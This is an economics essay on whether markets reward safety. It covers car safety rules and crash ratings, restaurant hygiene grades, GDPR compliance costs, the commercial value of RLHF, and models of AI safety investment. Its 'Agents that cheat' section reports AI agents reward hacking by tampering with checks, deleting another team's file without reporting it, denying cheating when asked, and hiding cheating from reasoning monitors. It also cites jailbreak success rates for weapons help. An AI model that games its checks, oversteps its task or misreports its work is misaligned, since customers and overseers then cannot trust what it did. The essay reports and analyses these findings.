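McNamara had warned his colleagues that the government would step in if the industry did not act, and in 1966 Congress passed a law that led to federal safety standards for new cars. According to Econlib, features that became compulsory in the 1960s included seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel. Ford had sold the padding as an option ten years earlier.

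The best-known attack on these rules is the economist Sam Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), which argued that drivers respond to better protection by taking more risks. Suppose that new equipment cuts an occupant's chance of dying in a crash by 20 percent, and that drivers who feel safer have 25 percent more crashes. Deaths inside the car stay the same, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. But the equipment doesn't protect pedestrians, so if crashes that involve them also rise by 25 percent, so do their deaths. Peltzman concluded that higher deaths outside the car had offset the lives saved inside it.

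Other researchers mostly accept some version of the mechanism but dispute its size. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several studies finding that seat belts and federally required designs had greatly reduced occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some extra risk-taking, but the engineering gains appeared to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting behaviour.

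This debate was about deaths, but it also bears on carmakers' profits. A driver who uses better brakes to drive faster still values them and may pay for them, even if pedestrians are no safer. Similarly, a company that buys a more reliable AI model may check the model's work less. The developer can then charge for the time this saves, even if almost as many harmful mistakes still reach other people.

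### Ratings and air bags

Legal minimums did not help buyers choose between cars that all met them. In the late 1970s the federal road safety agency began publishing crash-test results, which it now presents as star ratings. In 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit founded by insurers, began testing cars too, and it now gives the best performers a Top Safety Pick award.

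The institute believes that safety helps sell cars. In IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013), Volvo dealers reported that sales of the S60 saloon rose 41 percent in the week after it did well in a new test. Subaru dealers reported a 14 percent rise for the Forester, and Jeep dealers reported a 2 percent fall for the poorly rated Patriot. These figures are weak evidence because they compare one week with the week before, rely on dealers' reports, and were published by the institute whose tests they promote.

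Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, applied a much better method to new-car registrations in Texas from 2014 to 2019. A safe car may also be good in other ways, so its sales alone don't show what the award is worth. Duong and Scott therefore compared cars with the same results in all eight tests, some of which won the award under that year's criteria while others did not. They could do this because the institute changes its criteria almost every year. In 2019, for instance, it began to require at least an "acceptable" result in a crash test that had not counted towards the award in 2018, so a car could lose its award without performing any worse.

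In the study, the award raised demand for a model by 11 percent, which would lift a typical model's market share from 0.6 percent to nearly 0.67 percent. Applying older criteria, which should not have mattered to buyers, produced no significant effect. Manufacturers and dealers advertise the award heavily, so some of the gain may come from their marketing. A winning model gains mostly at the expense of other models, so the advantage would shrink if every car had the award. The institute generally makes the criteria harder over time, which helps preserve the advantage.

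Air bags sold well even without a rating. Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, found that carmakers offered them because buyers would pay for them, and that buyers became willing to pay more as accounts of real crashes spread through friends and the media. In one such crash, in Virginia in March 1990, two Chrysler LeBarons with air bags hit corner to corner at a closing speed of 70 miles an hour, and both drivers walked away with minor injuries (*The Rough Road To Air Bags*, Invention & Technology). By 1992 more than half of new cars had at least one air bag, partly because buyers wanted them and partly because a federal rule phased in from the late 1980s required some form of automatic restraint, which air bags satisfied.

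### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurants

Restaurants provide a clearer test of what a readable grade is worth. Los Angeles County had inspected its restaurants for years without showing customers the results. After a television station filmed filthy kitchens with hidden cameras in November 1997, the county introduced grade cards for restaurant windows within two months. Inspectors visited at random times, so some restaurants received their first card months before others for reasons unrelated to their business.

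Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched the inspections to sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before restaurants had to display their hygiene grades on cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene score did. Afterward, revenue rose by 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A, which is nearly 15,000 dollars a year for an average restaurant. It rose by 0.7 percent at those with a B and fell by 1 percent at those with a C. The owners' profits also depended on what the extra cleaning cost.

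The cards worked less well in towns that let restaurants choose whether to post them. Restaurants with an A gained only 3.3 percent there, and the differences between grades were not statistically significant. Jin and Leslie suspect that diners did not know posting was voluntary and assumed a missing card meant the inspector had not come yet. A restaurant with a B could therefore hide it without losing much business. AI developers that choose which safety results to publish can likewise hide bad ones, since a customer cannot easily tell an unpublished bad result from a test that nobody ran.

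It is much less certain that the cards made diners healthier. Jin and Leslie reported that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent, and many officials elsewhere cited the figure when they adopted grading. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards arrived, and that admissions were already falling from that peak. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same "effect".

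In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) accepted that the fall in foodborne illness was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule had improved restaurants there too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, doubted that one county's grade cards could have had such a large and immediate effect across the region. Their doubts seem justified, but they did not re-examine the revenue figures, so the evidence that customers reward a good grade is stronger than the evidence that the grade made anyone safer.

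### When buyers reward safety, and how AI compares

Buyers in these cases were mostly paying to protect themselves and their families. They are much less interested in protecting strangers, as the market for heavy cars shows. Duong and Scott estimate that an extra 1,000 pounds in one car raises the risk of a death in the car it hits by about 31 percent, yet many people buy heavy cars partly because they feel safer in them. Crash-test ratings leave weight out, since a frontal test simulates a collision between two cars of the same size. Duong and Scott estimate that if the ratings gave credit for weight, an extra 1,000 pounds would raise demand for a model by about another 20 percent, and the resulting deaths would cost other road users about $213 million a year. These figures are rough because they depend on an estimate that award-winning cars reduce the risk of death by 160 percent, which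 is impossible.

AI customers will probably likewise pay to avoid faults that hurt them, such as invented facts and leaked records, but not for a model's refusal to help a stranger make a weapon. Some buyers may even prefer a model that refuses nothing, much as some drivers prefer a heavier car, because it is more useful to them and the danger falls mostly on other people. Those other people, such as a pensioner defrauded with a chatbot's help, have no say in which model the buyer chooses.

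Buyers also need to trust the safety ratings. The insurance associations that founded IIHS covered 80 percent of the American car insurance market, and insurers benefit from accurate ratings because they pay for crashes. No large group of insurers has the same interest in AI ratings. Crash tests are also easier to trust because the car a buyer gets is essentially the same as the one tested. An AI developer can change its model a week after the test, and a downstream firm can give it new instructions and tools. Arbel adds that scores on AI safety tests tend to rise with a model's general ability, so a developer can improve its score without doing any safety work.

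A good measure helps only if customers can understand it, and the award and the letter in the window both reduced a long inspection to a result that buyers could read at a glance. Large companies may not need this, since a bank can pay specialists to study a developer's test results before it signs a contract, but someone choosing a chatbot at home will not do that. However, a single grade for AI would have to combine harms that have no common unit, and the weight given to each would determine which faults developers worked on. Experience is a poor substitute for a grade when the harm is rare. Drivers learned about air bags from daily crashes, but customers cannot learn from experience which developer is most likely to cause a disaster that has not happened yet.

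A rating body could use a simple badge to protect people who never buy the product. Duong and Scott assume that buyers respond to the badge without studying the separate tests. If so, the body could refuse it to any AI model that gives real help to criminals, and buyers would then reward developers for preventing harm to strangers. Arbel's proposed tax credit for customers who use certified systems would strengthen that incentive. Without the credit, buyers might value the badge less once they learned that some of its requirements had nothing to do with their own safety.

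## European data protection law and the firms it binds

People can rarely see how well a company protects the data it holds about them, and many of those people are not its customers, so the market gives companies little reason to take care. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), passed in April 2016 and enforced since May 2018, requires companies to protect this data. Economists have studied it more closely than any other strict rule on digital firms.

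The law covers any information about an identifiable person, including email and internet addresses. A firm needs a legal ground for using this data, such as the person's consent or the need to fulfil a contract. It must keep the data secure, record what it does with them, report breaches promptly, and correct or delete them on request. Many firms must also appoint a data protection officer. Firms outside the EU must comply if they sell to people inside it, and fines can reach 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger. The law requires "appropriate" security measures but mostly lets firms choose them. Porter favoured this kind of flexibility, but it can make it hard for a small firm that has no lawyers to know whether it has done enough.

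### The cost of holding data

The best evidence on costs comes from the billing records of a large cloud-computing provider. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) draws on them to compare about 37,000 firms that used data centres only in Europe or only in the United States. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2018. Two years after the law took effect, the European firms stored 26 percent less data than comparable American firms and used 15 percent less computing power.

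The law was meant to make firms keep less data, so a drop in storage is not in itself a loss. To estimate the cost, Demirer and colleagues looked at how much data firms stored for each hour of computing. If that amount falls while the provider's prices stay the same, the firm is behaving as if data had become more expensive. In the paper's 2026 revision, they estimated that the law raised the cost of data by 22 percent on average, with increases ranging from 15 percent in manufacturing to 28 percent in software.

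The effect on total costs was much smaller, because firms spend far more on computing than on storage. Software firms' combined cost of data and computing rose by 5.3 percent. They spend about 11.8 percent of their revenue on information technology, so their production costs rose by roughly 0.053 × 0.118, or 0.6 percent. Production costs rose by 0.16 percent in services and 0.08 percent in manufacturing. Across the EU, the increase comes to about 18 billion euros a year, though the last steps of this calculation rely on industry surveys and strong assumptions.

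These figures leave out one-off and fixed costs, such as a data protection officer's salary, and cover no multinationals. About 15 percent of the firms seemed to face lower data costs after the law. Demirer and colleagues attribute this mostly to noise but say the law may have ended wasteful data practices at some firms, much as Porter would have predicted.

### Profits and patents

Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, followed the profits of more than 276,000 patenting firms outside the EU from 2011 to 2020, comparing industries by the share of their output sold to European consumers. Across all industries they found no significant effect on profits. Among technology firms, those with high exposure to Europe earned 2.1 percent less profit after 2018, while their sales did not change. Their one-off expenses and wage bills rose, which suggests that profits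 fell because of compliance costs rather than lost customers.

The loss was no longer statistically significant from 2019 on, which Frey and Presidente take as a sign that it was temporary. That is plausible, but their 2019 sample is about half its usual size and they have almost no data for 2020, so they could easily have missed a lasting loss. Small firms seemed to suffer more when the researchers measured size by employees or assets, but not by sales. Frey and Presidente do not insist that the law caused these effects, since firms more exposed to Europe may also differ in ways the researchers could not observe.

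The estimates also changed substantially between versions. The 2022 working paper, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, put the average fall in profits at 8 percent and in sales at 2 percent. Tech Monitor reported from that early work that profits had fallen 4.6 percent at large IT firms and about 12 percent at small ones. The published figures are better, but such a large revision is a reason not to rely on any single number.

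The study also gives some support to the weak version of the Porter hypothesis. Firms that relied on digital products from the EU spent more on research after 2018 and filed more privacy patents, such as one for a "Data Consent Manager". They did not file more patents overall. Firms that sold directly to European consumers showed no significant increase even in privacy patents. Privacy inventions like these mostly help a firm obey the law, so they are more like a better scrubber than like Dow's redesigned process.

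### Apps that left the Google Play store

The best-known claim that the law damaged innovation comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. The number available fell by about a third in 2018, and the number of new apps each quarter fell by 47 percent. The apps that left had accounted for only about 3 percent of usage, so their exit mattered little to users. The missing new apps may have mattered more, because developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, almost as much as new apps overall. Using a model of how people choose between apps, the paper estimated that the law would eventually cut the benefit people get from apps by 32 percent.

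The study's acknowledged weakness is that it has no untreated group. In the year after the law took effect, 42 percent of apps by EU developers disappeared. In six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan, the figure ranged from 38 to 50 percent. Either the law affected apps worldwide or something else was removing them everywhere.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued that Google's own clean-up of its app store, rather than the GDPR, had caused the loss of apps. Google announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to meet newer technical standards, and then began its first big removal of outdated ones. More than 116,000 apps vanished on a single day, over a month before the law took effect. Apple, which had been clearing out old apps all along, saw no similar drop. Janßen and colleagues had supported their view that the law drove apps out by showing that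 the departing apps had received few updates and often requested sensitive data, but a clean-up of neglected and intrusive apps by Google would produce the same pattern.

The Oxford criticism seems right about the apps that left. It does less to weaken the finding about new apps, because new apps fell by half in Apple's store too. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. The law probably discouraged some new apps. But the fall in new apps began before the law took effect, and the 32 percent estimate attributes all of it to the law, so that estimate is better read as an upper limit.

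### Concentration among web vendors

Most websites use outside companies to sell their advertising space, count their visitors or host their videos, and these vendors often collect visitors' data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 websites used during 2018 when visited as if from France. One week after enforcement of the GDPR began, the websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15 percent. Websites tended to keep the biggest vendors and drop the others, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, mostly because the shares of Google and Facebook grew. Concentration rose just as much among websites that did not ask visitors for consent, so the websites themselves were choosing the big vendors, perhaps because those vendors seemed better or legally safer.

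By the end of the year both changes had disappeared, except in advertising, where concentration was still 6 percent higher than before the law. Regulators fined no firm in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have learned that they could return to their earlier practices. But vendor use had been growing for years, so that trend may explain part of the recovery. An AI safety law without visible enforcement could also produce compliance that lasts only a short time.

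The law also created a market for vendors that help websites comply with privacy rules. Websites' use of these vendors more than doubled, which benefited the vendors but was a cost to the websites.

### The gains these studies leave out

None of these studies estimates the value of the privacy that the law is meant to protect. Janßen and colleagues found that the share of new apps asking for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to a phone's location or contacts, fell from about 50 to 44 percent. Part of that fall continued an earlier trend. Nobody has a good estimate of what such changes are worth to the people whose data firms hold.

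It is just as hard to tell whether the law improved security. Regulators received 121,165 reports of data breaches in the year to January 2021, 19 percent more than the year before, but the increase may reflect either more breaches or better reporting.

Some firms did see offsetting benefits. Demirer and colleagues cite research finding that customers who still shared their data became more valuable to advertisers, and a study of a telecoms company that targeted its marketing better after asking for consent. Berjon argues more broadly, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, that dependable rules are a precondition of competitiveness because people do more business in a market where they trust the protections. If so, sales should have risen at firms exposed to European consumers, but Frey and Presidente found no rise. Trust may take longer to build than the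 period their data cover, but for now the argument lacks evidence.

European governments have meanwhile decided that the law costs too much. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which amends the GDPR and several other digital laws. The Commission said it would save businesses 5 billion euros by 2029 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Even if all of that came from data protection, it would be less than a third of what Demirer and colleagues estimate the GDPR costs in one year. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Their position keeps the definition of personal data, eases the use of such data to train AI and changes the cookie rules (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next.

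Critics such as Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, think the changes often come at the expense of privacy. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, adds that the Commission made its proposal without fully assessing its effects. The package therefore shows what governments believe the law costs, but provides very little evidence of its actual cost.

### How a fixed cost can help the largest firm

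Some compliance costs hardly depend on a firm's size. A company with ten thousand customers may need one data protection officer, the same number as a company with a million. Such costs can make the largest firm in a market richer even if the law produces no innovation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a market has one large firm with sales of 400 million euros and twenty small firms with sales of 10 million each, and that every firm makes a profit of 20 percent of sales. A new law then costs each firm 3 million euros a year, which turns each small firm's profit of 2 million into a loss of 1 million. Suppose ten small firms close as a result, and half their sales go to the large firm and half to the ten survivors. Each survivor now has sales of 15 million, which earn 3 million before the cost of the law, so it breaks even. The large firm has sales of 450 million, which earn 90 million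 before the cost of the law and 87 million after it, compared with 80 million before the law. Its market share rises from 67 to 75 percent.

In general, a firm gains if

*m* × Δ*S* > *F*

where *m* is its profit margin, Δ*S* is the sales it takes from rivals and *F* is the cost of complying. For the large firm, 0.2 × 50 million is 10 million, which exceeds 3 million.

The industry's total profit has fallen from 120 million euros to 87 million, and the 33 million difference is exactly what the eleven remaining firms spend on compliance. Under the strong version of the Porter hypothesis, a firm saves money by improving its process or product. Dow would have kept the savings from its redesigned process whatever its rivals did, but the large firm here gains only because the law binds its rivals too. A study that looked only at surviving firms could easily confuse these two kinds of gain, since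 average profit rises from 5.7 million euros before the law to 7.9 million after it.

There is fairly good evidence that the GDPR hurt small firms more than large ones. Demirer and colleagues estimated that it raised the cost of data by 29 percent for the smallest fifth of firms and by 14 percent for the largest. They measured only costs that grow with the amount of data, so including fixed costs would probably widen the gap. In surveys they cite, the total cost of compliance was about $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for the largest companies, which is about 40 times as much for companies that are usually much more than 40 times as big.

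There is much less evidence that the largest firms benefited from the law. Google and Facebook gained market share among web vendors, but most of the gain lasted only months, and nobody has shown that the law raised their profits. The largest firms also receive the largest fines, including 1.2 billion euros for Meta, Facebook's parent company, in 2023. Amazon, which was fined 746 million euros, now promotes a paper on the law's costs to small firms and calls for the law to be reformed. It would have little reason to do so if it expected to profit from its rivals' compliance costs.

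### Where the comparison with frontier AI breaks down

The large firm in the example gains because small rivals close, but frontier AI developers have few small rivals. The few frontier developers each spend so much on computing power that a fixed 10 million dollars a year for safety tests would not drive any of them out. It would barely change their market shares, and it would add little to the expense that already keeps newcomers away.

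AI developers' larger safety costs are also not fixed. A developer that delays a model by a month to correct a fault loses a month of the model's revenue. That might be $1 billion for the market leader and $100 million for a smaller rival, so size gives the leader no advantage. The leader may even lose more relative to its size, because a delay gives competitors time to catch up. A safety law that mainly causes delays would therefore be a poor way for a leading developer to gain market share, unless the law delayed rivals for longer.

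The GDPR is a much better guide to how a safety law would affect downstream firms. A law that required each one to document and test its system would impose the kind of fixed cost described in the example. Some would close, and others would probably build on the model of whichever provider did most of their paperwork or seemed legally safest, as websites seem to have done with Google. A large provider could then profit from a safety law that bound its customers, without making its own models any safer. Lawmakers can limit this by scaling duties to a firm's size or to the power of its model, as the EU AI Act does by reserving its heaviest duties on general-purpose models for the most capable ones.

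## Training on human feedback, a safety method that improved the product

Within AI, the clearest example of safety research that earned money is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers who worried about the safety of future AI systems developed the method, though no law required them to, and it helped turn an awkward text predictor into ChatGPT.

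### From Atari games to chatbots

Engineers often train an AI system with a formula that scores its behaviour. This works for a game with points, but nobody can write a formula for an honest or useful answer, and a system trained on a badly chosen score may do things nobody wanted. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) replaced the formula with human judgement. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip in each pair. A second model learned to predict these choices, and the system practised until that model scored it highly. Collecting 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of human work, which would cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage.

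Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, saw training on human feedback as groundwork for harder methods, in which AI systems would help people judge work too complicated for them to judge alone. Other researchers adapted it to language models, at first to summarise texts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues then applied it to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). GPT-3 was a large model that had learned to predict the next word of text taken mostly from the internet, so it would often continue a question instead of answering it. OpenAI's alignment team made the retrained versions, called InstructGPT, in three steps.

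First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers.

Second, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. From these pairs a reward model learned to give every answer a score. The rule that links scores to choices, which *B-Pref* (2021) sets out for the original method, comes to

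*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

where *a* and *b* are the scores of two answers and *P* is the predicted chance that a person prefers the one that scored *a*. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance. An answer that scores one point higher has a 73 percent chance, and one that scores three points higher has a 95 percent chance. The reward model predicted the choices of contractors it had not learned from about 70 percent of the time. That is close to the ceiling, since the contractors agreed with one another only 73 percent of the time.

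Third, the model wrote answers to 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and training adjusted the model to raise its scores. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from the version that imitated the contractors, because otherwise it could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### What InstructGPT gained and what it cost

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples. A second group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of its answers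 and GPT-3 in 41 percent. These ratings don't measure sales, but the test prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the raters were judging the kind of work that customers wanted.

The gain took little extra computing. Training the original GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at a thousand trillion calculations a second. Training it to imitate the contractors took another 4.9 and the final step took 60, which together added about 1.8 percent. These figures leave out the contractors' pay and the experimental runs, but Ouyang and colleagues put the total cost, including both, at a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost. They concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model.

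At first the method had an alignment tax, meaning that the retrained model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. To remedy this, Ouyang and colleagues kept training the model on the kind of text GPT-3 had originally learned from, with eight such passages for every scored answer. This doubled the length of the final step but hardly changed the raters' preferences. The table gives the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few worked examples.

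| Test | GPT-3 | Human feedback alone | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Some of the loss in performance remained even with the remedy. Without worked examples in the prompt, the score on DROP fell from 27.5 for GPT-3 to 15.2 for InstructGPT. But many customers would not have noticed, because such tests mostly measure classification and question answering, which made up only about 18 percent of customers' requests. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent.

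It is less clear how much safer the model became. InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic passages than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but no fewer when the prompt did not. When asked for offensive text, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. It was also no less biased. If a customer's request conflicted with avoiding harm, the training favored the request, and OpenAI left refusals for later work. The training fixed faults that bothered customers, but it could also make the model more helpful with harmful requests. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 replied with a list of unrelated questions, while InstructGPT offered advice.

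### Was it safety research?

OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way, starting from a newer model, and released it in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January, and could not recall a faster start for a consumer internet app. This growth could be taken as evidence that safety research had paid for itself many times over. But some people in AI safety concluded that the research had in effect been product development and had sped up a dangerous race.

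Christiano replied to them in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was designed for ordinary users and easy to access, and because few people had realised how good language models already were. He also thought companies would have developed RLHF anyway once they needed it, but that having it sooner helped safety researchers, who could not easily study the harder failures until the basic method was in use. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

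Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited most of its success to RLHF. As evidence, he cited the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which became notorious for hostility to users. Habryka thought Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and called the result economically unviable. But his claim about the training relied on an outsider's guess, and another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained the model badly.

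Their positions were closer than they first seemed. Habryka was counting 200 to 500 billion dollars of AI investment a year, so his 10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano said he could probably accept. They still disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT's release. Christiano estimated one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated eight to sixteen.

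Another criticism was that the defence undermines itself. If companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers who worked on it achieved nothing, and if companies would not have, the researchers made AI more dangerous. Christiano answered that doing useful work sooner has value even if somebody would have done it later, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This seems right, but how much RLHF has benefited safety is still a matter of opinion.

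The critics' account is more favourable to safety research than Christiano's. If Habryka is right, a method that came out of safety research was the main reason for the most successful AI product of its time. If Christiano is right, the method brought in some money, but OpenAI could have earned most of it with a simpler one. The best available comparison is between two OpenAI models from 2022. One learned to imitate the answers that human reviewers had rated highest, and the other was trained with the full RLHF process. Christiano saw only a modest difference between them, and the models may also have learned from different data. Because both relied on people's judgements of answers, the comparison is evidence that one way of using human feedback was not much better than another, but it is little evidence about the value of human feedback itself.

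A company earns the same from a useful method whatever its inventors intended, but their motive matters to the objection that firms already take every profitable opportunity. According to Christiano, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. Companies may therefore have overlooked a profitable method until people with another motive tried it, much as Porter and van der Linde would have expected, except that no regulator was involved. OpenAI published the method, so its competitors could use it too.

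### Agents that cheat

By 2026 developers were selling agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks, such as repairing software, with little supervision. Developers train agents partly by rewarding results, so an agent may learn to get the reward without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that checks its work. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is a safety problem because an agent that cheats on small tasks may also cheat on more important ones. It is also a product defect, because a customer may pay for a repair and get only a tampered test.

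In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model's agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, described in Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using, without reporting it. The table combines rates from the tracker with others from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

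| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

With 25 scenarios, a gap of a few points may reflect which scenarios Gray Swan chose, but the difference between 1 percent and 50 percent does not. The low rates show that developers can nearly eliminate cheating on tasks like these, and developers have a commercial reason to try. The figures do not show that customers caused the low rates, and companies were still selling models that cheated in half the runs or more.

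One reason may be that customers often cannot tell. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A customer who relies on an agent's own account of its work may never find out. Gray Swan intends its tracker to help businesses judge the risk of adopting a model. Most public data on model safety comes from the developers themselves, so the tracker could do for agents what crash-test ratings did for cars.

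Developers face a similar difficulty in training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty affected the model's written reasoning. Mentions of cheating fell by 61 percent, but signs of actual cheating rose by 26 percent, and the share of cheating that the model never mentioned grew from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Christiano acknowledged the same risk in RLHF, which trains models to avoid whatever looks bad to the people judging them, even though some things that look fine are bad.

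### Which safety work customers reward

Customers reward a developer for fixing faults that affect them and that they can detect. InstructGPT invented fewer facts and followed instructions better than GPT-3, and users could notice both improvements within a few hours. If customers can't detect a fault that affects them, they will pay as much for a model that hides it as for one without it, and hiding it may be cheaper than fixing it. Independent tests can make fixing such faults profitable by revealing them, at least to customers who read the results. Customers may even prefer some faults, such as flattery.

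Customers have little reason to pay for protecting strangers. Filters that block help with weapons even leave them worse off, since the filters use computing power and sometimes refuse legitimate requests. Ouyang and colleagues warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high alignment tax, and that warning applies best to safeguards like these.

Even so, developers spend money on safeguards. In Gray Swan's tests, a single attempt to get past a model's safeguards and obtain help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4 percent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent with Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9 and 6.2 percent. Companies could be paying for this protection because they fear lawsuits or new laws, because they worry about their reputation, or because their staff believe in it, and the test results can't show which.

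Research on overseeing AI systems more capable than their human judges has the weakest commercial case, because most of the customers who would benefit from it are in the future. Christiano saw RLHF as preparation for this work. A government with a limited AI safety budget would therefore do better to spend it on this research and on safeguards against weapons than on teaching chatbots to follow instructions, which companies already pay for.

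## What economic models predict for AI developers

Developers have a commercial reason to fix faults that harm their customers. It is harder to say how much safety this incentive produces, or how much a law would change that amount. Economists have begun to study these questions with formal models that assume each firm maximizes profit. A model can separate causes that occur together in real cases, but its predictions are only as reliable as its assumptions. Some models concern everyday accidents in products built on AI, such as wrong advice from a chatbot. Others concern the race to build the most capable AI, in which a disaster would ruin every developer.

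### How much safety a downstream firm buys

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to its AI model to several competing firms. The firms might be travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot cuts an agency's costs but sometimes gives a customer wrong advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation or leads to fines. Both the provider and the agencies can make such accidents rarer by collecting data for safety training. The provider invests first and then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency then decides how much of its own data to add, and finally the agencies compete for customers.

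Tsoy assumes that accidents become rarer in a regular way as safety data grow, as other errors of AI models do. If a firm's model has *k* units of safety data behind it, and each unit costs *λ*, accidents and data together cost the firm

*bA* / *k*^*β* + *λk*

Here *b* is the size of the accident problem before any extra training, *A* is how strongly the firm's profit responds to its production costs, and *β* is how quickly more data make accidents rarer. The firm stops where the last unit of data saves as much as it costs, which gives

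*k_m* = (*βbA* / *λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*))

For example, if we ignore the provider's contribution and set *β* = 1, *bA* = 100 and *λ* = 1, the firm chooses 10 units. It spends 10 on data and loses 10 to accidents, for a total cost of 20. If the total harm from accidents, including harm to people who never deal with the firm, is four times the firm's own loss, the best level for society is the square root of 400, or 20 units.

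| Safety data | Firm's total cost | Harm to others | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (the firm's choice) | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 15 (a legal floor) | 21.67 | 20 | 41.67 |
| 20 (best for society) | 25 | 15 | 40 |

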